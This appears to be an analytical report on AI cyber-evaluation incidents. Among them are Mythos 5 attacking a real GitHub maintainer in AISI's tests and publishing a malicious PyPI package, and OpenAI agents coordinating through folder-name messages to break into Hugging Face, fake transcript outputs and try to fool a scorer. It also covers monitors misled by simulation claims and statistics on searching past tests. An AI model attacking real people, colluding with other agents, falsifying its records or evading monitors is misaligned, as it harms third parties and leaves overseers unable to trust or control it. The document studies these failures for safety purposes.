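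AISI published its own investigation on 23 October. By then Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whereas AISI had previously had only summaries. When the researchers reran the scenario with summarised reasoning, between 15 and 45 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue, as did the original July record. AISI thinks a separate model that writes the summaries produced these refusals, but a reader in August could easily have concluded that the agent had moral objections and acted against them.

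### Replaying the July run

AISI could not rerun the original test on the open internet without risking another attack on the maintainer, so it used a simulator with no internet access that made up a realistic result for each command. In long runs, when an agent's record grows too long for the model to process, the software routinely condenses it into notes, called a compaction summary, and the agent continues from those. The researchers produced a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns.

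The original notes called the developers "personas", as though they were characters. The researchers replaced this with neutral wording and then added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they explained that a developer's account was older than the exercise, that the link to the range was a coincidence of names, and that the developers were not authorised targets. Each model did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same notes and asked it directly whether the maintainer was real, whether an attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

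Once about four clarifications were added, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour stayed the same, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications.

The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, with an instruction to undo anything the model had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. AISI is right to find this concerning, but the drop is also important. Facts about the situation had made no visible difference, while a direct prohibition prevented most of the attacks. The instruction AISI left out in July would therefore probably have helped a good deal, though with so few runs the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent.

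Other models behaved similarly, if less consistently. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

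The comparison is also a little unfair to the other models. They were continuing from notes that Mythos 5 had written, with a false GitHub account already open and a booby-trapped bug report already posted. AISI counted a run as a continued attack even if the model only prepared one. Still, a model that recognised the problem could have removed the hostile material, and those that stopped usually left it in place.

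### Bad reasons for calling people simulated

In July the agent had treated the developers as part of the exercise. To find out whether this was a reasonable mistake, the researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real and examined their reasons. The researchers listed 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid.

The most common reason concerned a file in the project called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted as a target. But many human programmers use the assistant, so the file doesn't show whether a maintainer is a person or an AI agent. AISI catalogued this reason in 90 per cent of responses. Other reasons were circular. In about a third of responses, the model argued that the exercise must be solvable, so whatever route it had found must be the intended one.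 In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although Mythos 5 had come into use in June of that year.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack proceed. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks the motive is to complete the assigned task.

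The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a poor argument for that correct conclusion would have been harder to notice and class as clearly invalid. A further experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers took the 25 Mythos 5 runs with all 16 clarifications and questioned the model after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when another model assessed what the agent had learned along the way, it found that the new evidence pointed against a link with the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only 1. If the agent had been making an honest mistake, it should have made it less often as contrary evidence accumulated.

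### A hundred other scenarios

The July run produced only one transcript, so AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to that run. Each began with notes describing earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards a supply-chain attack on someone outside the exercise, from looking into a third party to trying to deliver malicious code.

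| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
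| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might attempt it. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs before the exercise ended.

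Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack here, but all three often continued the attack they found in Mythos 5's notes. The difference may be partly due to what AISI counted, but it also suggests that a model is much more likely to continue an attack than to start one.

### Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents

In its September assessment, Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was already doing, and the other was recklessness, in which it pursued the task even when that could cause harm.

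The three cases look similar but seem to have had different causes. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of the agent's commands one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The agent also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests that the difference had little influence on what it did.

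An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but that may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Better instructions might well have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would have been less reliable for Mythos 5.

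Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 stood down when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. AISI's 16 clarifications had no such effect. The two results may be compatible, because AISI's edited notes gave the model a warning but still listed the attack on the project among the next steps.

### Anthropic's account of the AISI case

Anthropic published its account of the July incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day that AISI's investigation appeared. The two teams had shared transcripts and discussed findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working independently. AISI also had a reason to focus on the model, and Anthropic had a reason to focus on the test.

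Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July transcript from a chosen point with Mythos 5 and three other models. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of runs, and the other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

Its researchers also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. In six, the agent repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An agent can guess at a password without believing that a stranger is simulated, so mistaking real people for simulated ones can't explain everything that happened in July.

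XenoSpectrum also reports that the agent tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs that had the faulty instructions, a figure AISI's August post did not include. In those seven runs, the agent was breaking an explicit rule, although the rule was a mistake.

Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Whether they would have depends on the kind of monitor. In September Anthropic had found that its new live monitors reliably caught similar behaviour in its own incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A model's belief that it is in a simulation can therefore mislead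 its overseer as well as excuse the act, which strengthens the case for monitors that check where an action is directed.

### From the replicas to the real event

The replays rule out one simple explanation of what happened in July, that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the facts. They don't establish what the original agent believed. A replay shows how the model behaves from a given starting point, and AISI started these replays after the agent had planned the attack and created the account to carry it out. They therefore don't show what first led the agent to plan the attack.

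Of the possible explanations for the agents' behaviour, AISI tested the task itself least. AISI's clarifications told the agent that the developers were real people outside the exercise and that it was on the real internet, but none corrected the faulty instructions given in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI could easily have run the same exercise with correct and incorrect instructions and compared how often the agent looked for outside targets. Until someone does this, AISI's claim that the prompts don't fully explain the behaviour remains likely but unmeasured.

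Every one of the hundred simulated scenarios began with an agent that had already failed, so the 60 per cent rate describes what Mythos 5 does when it is stuck. It should not be applied to the Mythos 5 runs in July, when 9 of 43 involved an unsanctioned action of any kind.

The measurement also has weaknesses. Opus 5, one of the models under test, both ran the simulations and classified the results. AISI acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour. The replicas were also simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was correct in that setting. This last problem seems small for Mythos 5, which considered the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9 per cent of the replays AISI checked. It was serious enough for GPT-6 Astra that AISI left that model out of its main replay results.

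The most plausible reading of what happened in July combines the three explanations. On this reading, the agent could not find a permitted solution to the exercise, so it looked outside. It then favoured whatever conclusion let it continue, such as the idea that the developers were simulated. According to AISI's August report, the agent had rejected a different attack because it would cause real harm. This fits the combined reading, since an agent wholly indifferent to harm would not have done so.

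### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason matters because a company may cite such a drop as evidence that it has fixed the problem.

Anthropic suspects that its newer models attacked less often because of better training. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but the behaviour had declined across its released models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues say the newer models may instead have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and a model that suspects it is being tested generally doesn't attack.

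Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence than a comparison between releases because it deliberately changed one thing. But Anthropic measured the result with another evaluation, and a model that had learned to spot evaluations would do well on that too. AISI can't settle the question either, because it has no detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. AISI's caution seems right on the published evidence. Anthropic was similarly cautious in September, when it said it was unsure how far its simulated results would carry over to the real world.

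The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's September replica of the PyPI case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In AISI's hundred scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack in at most 1 per cent of runs. Because the rates differ so much between the two simulations, they are a poor guide to what the models would do outside a simulation.

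The rate for OpenAI's models, by contrast, rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI suggests that this may be partly because the newer models are more capable, since practical barriers stop a stronger model less often.

### When a model says it is in a simulation

AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that the environment is simulated. Its main reason is that such statements are unreliable. They were false in July and again in the PyPI case. OpenAI has also found apparent awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal use of its models, where the work is real. If evaluators discounted every attack accompanied by such a statement, they would be most lenient towards the models that produce these statements most often.

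In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Attacking an invented person harms nobody, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat it as a game, so Astra's 32 per cent attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people. AISI accepts this, but points out that the attacks were still outside Astra's task and instructions.

That reply answers only part of the objection. Breaking the rules of an exercise is a fault even if the victims aren't real, but it is less serious than being willing to hurt people. An evaluator can reasonably count Astra's attacks as evidence that it doesn't follow its instructions, while leaving open how often it would attack someone it recognised as real. The objection is much weaker for Mythos 5, because in some of AISI's replays the model wrote that a real person would be harmed and then continued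 the attack.

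## Searching past tests, changing the set-up and resuming

AISI noticed the July agents only because one of them used Tor, so agents in its earlier tests could have behaved just as badly over an ordinary connection without setting off an alert. In August AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

An evaluator should search its past tests mainly for the sake of the people its agents may have affected. Code or accounts that an agent left behind could still be causing trouble, and the victims may not know. The search also tests AISI's claim that it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people.

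### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to start its own search five days before AISI's alert, and Anthropic has published more about how its search went. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought its models could have reached the internet. A fourth incident came to light in August.

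| Model | Runs | What the model did | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | July |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July |
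| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | August |

All four incidents happened in misconfigured exercises built by Irregular, the testing company that also ran the faulty OpenAI exercise. On 27 July, Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations from the July review. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Evaluators therefore can't rely on victims to report intrusions.

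The fourth incident dated from January, whereas Anthropic's July post had put the earliest ones in April. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the first search had missed it too. Anthropic explains that it used an AI agent for that search because it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so it apparently never read the January one. Staff came across the set while gathering material for METR, scanned it and found the incident. Preparing for an outside review was thus useful before the review began, because someone had to assemble a complete set of records.

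Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cyber tests and training exercises. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic already knew about all four when it started this scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the scan had been needed to find them.

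The wider scan corrected the main weakness of the first one by looking for evidence of a connection in the transcripts themselves, rather than relying on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests had been online. But finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the scan works. A scan that caught just half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and this scan's designers knew what they were looking for. Claude may also share a blind spot with the models it was checking, like the Anthropic monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled.

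Re-examining a known incident can also change the account of it. In a July post, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic added in its September assessment that the model had also deleted records.

### Knowing which runs to search

Irregular carried out its own review. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers to "a few interactions" in which unintended internet access led models to take offensive action in the real world. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, had said its three July incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. The two companies may use "scenario" differently, but Irregular's other customers would need to know which description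 to use when deciding which old runs to check.

The SC Media commentary argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer, months later, whether the customer's tests ran under a faulty configuration. It proposes that each evaluation leave a record, like those software teams keep, of which version ran, with what settings and who approved it. This is a good idea, but a record of the intended settings would not have helped Anthropic, because these tests were meant to be offline. The record would also have to show which connections the testing machines actually made.

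### AISI's search

AISI wrote in its technical report that it had so far scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews. No post title on AISI's blog up to mid-November 2026 mentions a result. Outsiders can't tell whether the search is unfinished or found nothing AISI thought worth a post. AISI could make this clearer by publishing a sentence on the interim result.

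Those figures average about 100 messages per transcript. The July runs averaged about 1,700, based on Gooding's figure of 212,840 messages for all 122. Unless AISI counted messages differently in the two cases, most of the older runs were much shorter. The main July run lasted about 34 hours, and a shorter run gives an agent less time to get stuck and start looking elsewhere. The total of 40,000 therefore probably overstates how much comparable testing AISI has searched. The number of older runs that were long and had internet access would be more informative.

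AISI has at least one earlier case to check the search against. Its post on cheating described an agent that used an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. If the transcript of that run is among the 40,000, an effective search should flag it.

### What a finding of "no other cases" is worth

Nobody can read 40,000 transcripts closely, so a search usually has three stages, each of which can miss real cases. An automated scan of every transcript flags anything suspicious. A second automated pass, often by a more capable model, discards the obvious false alarms, and people read what remains.

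Suppose that the 40,000 transcripts contain ten real cases, and that the scan catches 80 per cent of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other transcripts. These numbers are invented for illustration, apart from the total of 40,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary transcripts | 400 | 39,590 | 39,990 |
| All transcripts | 408 | 39,592 | 40,000 |

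Only about one in 50 of the 408 flagged transcripts is a real case. If a person needed half an hour for each, reading them all would take about five working weeks. A second automated pass that kept 90 per cent of the real cases and discarded 90 per cent of the false alarms would leave about 47 to read, but it would lower overall sensitivity from 80 to 72 per cent.

The chance that the first scan catches all ten real cases is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. The second pass lowers it to about 4 per cent. An evaluator that found eight cases and announced that there were no others would therefore very probably be wrong. Dividing the eight by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives a better estimate of ten cases in total, with two still missing.

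A search that finds nothing at all is more reassuring, though less so than it sounds. If there are k real cases and the scan has sensitivity s, the chance of missing every one is:

(1 − s)^k

A scan with 80 per cent sensitivity has a 20 per cent chance of missing a single case, a 4 per cent chance of missing both of two cases and a less than 1 per cent chance of missing all three of three. If the scan finds nothing, many hidden cases are unlikely, but one is still quite possible. If the evaluator had thought one case and none equally likely, an empty result would reduce the chance of one to about one in six. Most of the worst behaviour in July came from one run, so a single case can be serious.

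The calculation assumes that every relevant transcript is in the pool and that the scanner misses cases independently of one another. Anthropic's first search left out relevant transcripts, and even a good scanner can't find cases in transcripts it doesn't scan. Misses would also not be independent if the scanner tended to treat agents' claims that they were in a simulation as true, because it would then miss a whole class of cases at once.

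An evaluator can estimate sensitivity by planting known cases among the old transcripts and counting how many the scan finds. AISI has ten real cases from July and could add simulated ones. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is less useful when the behaviour is rare. In the example, someone could read 1,000 of them and find no cases, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level there could still be about 120 among the 39,592.

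METR has given no such figures for its own tests. In its post of 31 August about break-ins by outside attackers, METR mentioned an initial scan of its evaluations and said it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which is a weaker claim than saying there were no cases. It did not say how many transcripts it had scanned or how. It promised a more detailed update soon, but none appears to have followed. METR has more reason than most evaluators to publish its method, because it expects to judge other organisations' searches.

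### AISI's three repairs

In August, AISI committed to making three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it reported that it had made them.

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, so that an agent could reach only what its task required. This brought the cyber ranges up to the standard of its other evaluations. The change in procedure may matter more. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default. The justification could become a formality, because nearly every hacking test is more realistic with an open connection. The rule will work best if the person who approves access doesn't also need the test results.

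It also promised live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. Blocking is safer, because an alert achieves little if nobody is there to read it. It will ruin some legitimate runs, but that seems acceptable for tests with internet access. Anthropic chose to block. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new classifier that stops the agent's action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

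General security monitoring is a poor substitute for searching past tests, because an organisation that tests AI on a large scale gets used to odd activity. Thieves used a stolen METR key to run up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its own evaluations routinely involve heavy use and produce many spurious errors.

The third commitment concerned test design. AISI said that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance how far it could get. This is sounder than relying on instructions, which Mythos 5 sometimes ignored in AISI's replays. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, which directly addresses July's faulty prompts. A tester can check a task by completing it with exactly the instructions and permissions the agent will have.

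Checks of this kind reduce mistakes but won't eliminate them. The router fault in the Zero Energy range got through even though, as Help Net Security reports, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the range's security architecture.

### The decision to resume

AISI announced on 1 October that it was able to resume most evaluation activity that week, a little over nine weeks after the alert. The word "most" suggests that some tests stayed on hold. AISI described the changes as the first phase of its security work and said more remained to be done.

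Anthropic was quicker than AISI and had resumed external cyber testing by 31 August, less than six weeks after stopping it. The two organisations had different faults to fix, so this doesn't show that AISI was slow or that AISI's repairs were better. AISI's pause had a drawback, because companies kept developing new models in the meantime, but some related work continued. On 28 September AISI published simulation results on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

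AISI says several of its teams worked on the repairs with support from the NCSC, and that they also improved how the institute makes decisions about risk during evaluations. The improvement to decision-making matters because new network controls will become outdated, as AISI's earlier risk judgement did, unless someone has the job of revisiting them. The NCSC has relevant expertise, but its involvement isn't an independent check, because it is another government body and helped with the work.

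AISI resumed testing three weeks before it published its investigation into why the agents had behaved that way. This was defensible, because limits on a network connection work whatever the agent's motive. Resuming without a published result from the search of old transcripts is harder to defend, because an older case might have revealed a route to the outside that the July agents never tried and that AISI would have wanted to close first.

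In May, METR took nearly all its public-facing services offline after a tip-off that hackers were targeting it. A few days later it restored one of them without noticing a bug that could expose unpublished evaluation data. METR took the service down again only after an independent security researcher reported the bug. The attackers had probed that service earlier but did not return to it, so the mistake did no damage.

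### What would confirm the repairs

Outsiders can compare AISI's changes with *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published on the Australian government's cyber security website on 12 November. It applies to tests like AISI's, in which agents have tools or network access and testers may have switched off the model's safeguards. The guidance recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also tells testers to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials and rehearse emergency shutdowns, and it warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

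AISI's three commitments cover many of the same points, but they don't include rehearsing shutdowns. AISI's staff did stop every run within an hour in July, on a morning when the right people were available. A rehearsal would show whether they could do it on a Sunday night.

A list of controls doesn't show whether the controls work, so an outsider would want two kinds of evidence for each change:

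| Change | Evidence that AISI made it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Who approves access, and how many requests they have approved and refused | An outside tester fails to reach forbidden addresses from inside a range |
| Live monitoring | The share of runs it covers, and who responds at night | The share of staged violations it catches, how quickly, and with how many false alarms |
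| Test design | A recorded solution for each task, reached under the agent's own conditions | Few set-up faults discovered after runs have begun |
| Search of past tests | Which transcripts it covered and what counted as a case | The share of planted cases it found |

AISI could publish most of these figures without helping an attacker, because they reveal very little about how the controls work. It could show the more sensitive details to a reviewer in private.

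The staged violations should be designed by people who did not build the monitor, because a monitor that AISI built after July will presumably catch a repeat of what happened in July. AISI already has a team that tries to defeat AI companies' monitors. It could ask that team to attack its own monitor and publish how often the attacks succeeded. An outside team would be more convincing, since its members would not have to worry about embarrassing colleagues.

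## Setting the terms of an outside review: METR at OpenAI

Outside reviewers can judge only what the organisation under review lets them see, and the two sides usually agree on that access before the work starts. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much these terms matter. OpenAI widened METR's access twice during the work, and METR learned a great deal each time.

### The terms that decide what a review can find

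METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives most of the review's terms along with its findings.

| Term | What it decides | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the reviewers may answer | Seven questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour |
| Period covered | Which events they may examine | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
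| Time on site | How much they can read, and whether they can check their own work | Six days over three visits |
| Transcripts | Whether they see the whole event or a selection | About 1,300, including the agents' full reasoning |
| Staff | Whether they can ask how the company gathered the records | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth |
| Models | Whether they can rerun the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved |
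| Publication | Whether the public sees the reviewers' own account | METR published its own report on the same day as OpenAI's |
| Redaction | What the company can remove, and whether readers find out | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the broad terms; METR added a redaction statement |
| Payment | Whether the reviewers have a financial reason to please | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing |
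| Follow-up | Whether the reviewers can return and check the repairs | Two return visits, but no review of the repairs |

Scope and dates are the hardest limits to overcome. Reviewers who are short of time can work late or ask for another visit, but no amount of time will let them judge whether repairs work if they aren't allowed to examine them. The terms also depend on one another. A thousand transcripts are of little use to reviewers with two days to read them, and wide access achieves less if the company can delete their findings.

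Payment was probably the least troublesome term of the review. METR used the free computing for the analysis, and none of it went to METR's staff. METR can also afford to work without fees. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to fund investigations of AI incidents.

### The attack in brief

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. About 95 per cent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which would mean that many agents had an impossible task.

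OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same copy of Artifactory. On the evening of 8 July, one of them began leaving messages there by creating folders with the messages as their names. Others soon found the folders and replied.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. They did not use this method because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they believed existed, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July, and by the following afternoon another was running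 its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

### What METR found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

The agents did most of the coordination themselves. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The second agent handed out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the result. An investigator who read only one of those transcripts would have struggled to see why the agent had done it.

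METR also revised the explanation of the attack's motive. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described it as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. The revision is fairly tentative because METR did not check the classifications carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

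The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the exercise, although it scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. Mythos 5, by contrast, had treated real developers as characters in AISI's exercise. Clearer signs of what was real would therefore have done little to stop OpenAI's agents.

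A few agents showed restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. But METR scanned all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

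The finding with the widest consequences for investigators is that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained commands or results that the agent had faked. An agent would appear to run one command while running another, or replace the real output with its own text. The cases METR found were all small, obvious trials meant to deceive the scorer, not OpenAI's staff. Even so, anyone who investigates an incident from transcripts now has to ask whether the agent could have altered them.

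OpenAI released its own 38-page report on the same day. According to The Indian Express, it covered the incident's full two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report, which covered little more than a week. METR mainly added a detailed account of how the agents reasoned and organised themselves. Agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

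### How wider access changed the findings

The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The original plan gave them two days on site. They started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. They got the full record of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they noted that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

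On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the reviewers tested how complete their evidence was. They took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR had therefore been studying a minority of the activity, in transcripts that OpenAI, the company under review, had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion.

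METR recorded this gap in its second draft. OpenAI then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had found the transcripts with a simple search for the message board's name, a method METR could understand and assess. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

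The reviewers did not learn until this third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed the faking. One of the seven agreed questions was whether the agents had taken active steps to conceal what they did, so a review that ended on 31 July, as planned, would have given a seriously incomplete answer. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team did not find out how the agents had organised themselves until its last day at OpenAI.

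To its credit, OpenAI let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber filters for the analysis, raised METR's rate limit for processing data tenfold, and gave it a much larger dataset during a busy period. But on 3 August OpenAI had turned down METR's proposal for broader data, saying it would take substantial extra time to assemble. METR's insistence on writing down what was missing seems to have helped it get more data, and reviewers who had agreed to keep quiet about such gaps would have had much less influence.

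### What METR could not establish

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

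The assistants also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the assistant did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second assistant to review the case, it suggested the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had.

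These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the board's own records and should be fairly reliable. The 96 faked transcripts are a minimum, because METR knows of cases that its scan missed. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the weakest of the main findings, since a credulous assistant would tend to overlook such deception.

METR also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't replay the incident with changed facts, as AISI later did with Mythos 5, and had to rely heavily on what the agents had written about their reasons.

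The cut-off date also left METR less sure of its evidence about the attack itself. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory, where the message board was. OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July, so agents could have edited or deleted messages before then. METR couldn't check the transcripts from those days because they fell outside the agreed period. It thinks tampering was unlikely, since it never saw an agent delete a message successfully.

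### Redaction and softer kinds of influence

METR states on the report's first page that, apart from the removals mentioned in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Such a statement lets a reviewer warn readers about an important omission without revealing what was omitted. It depends on the reviewer's judgement of what is important, but readers who trust the reviewer can at least tell whether the published version is seriously misleading.

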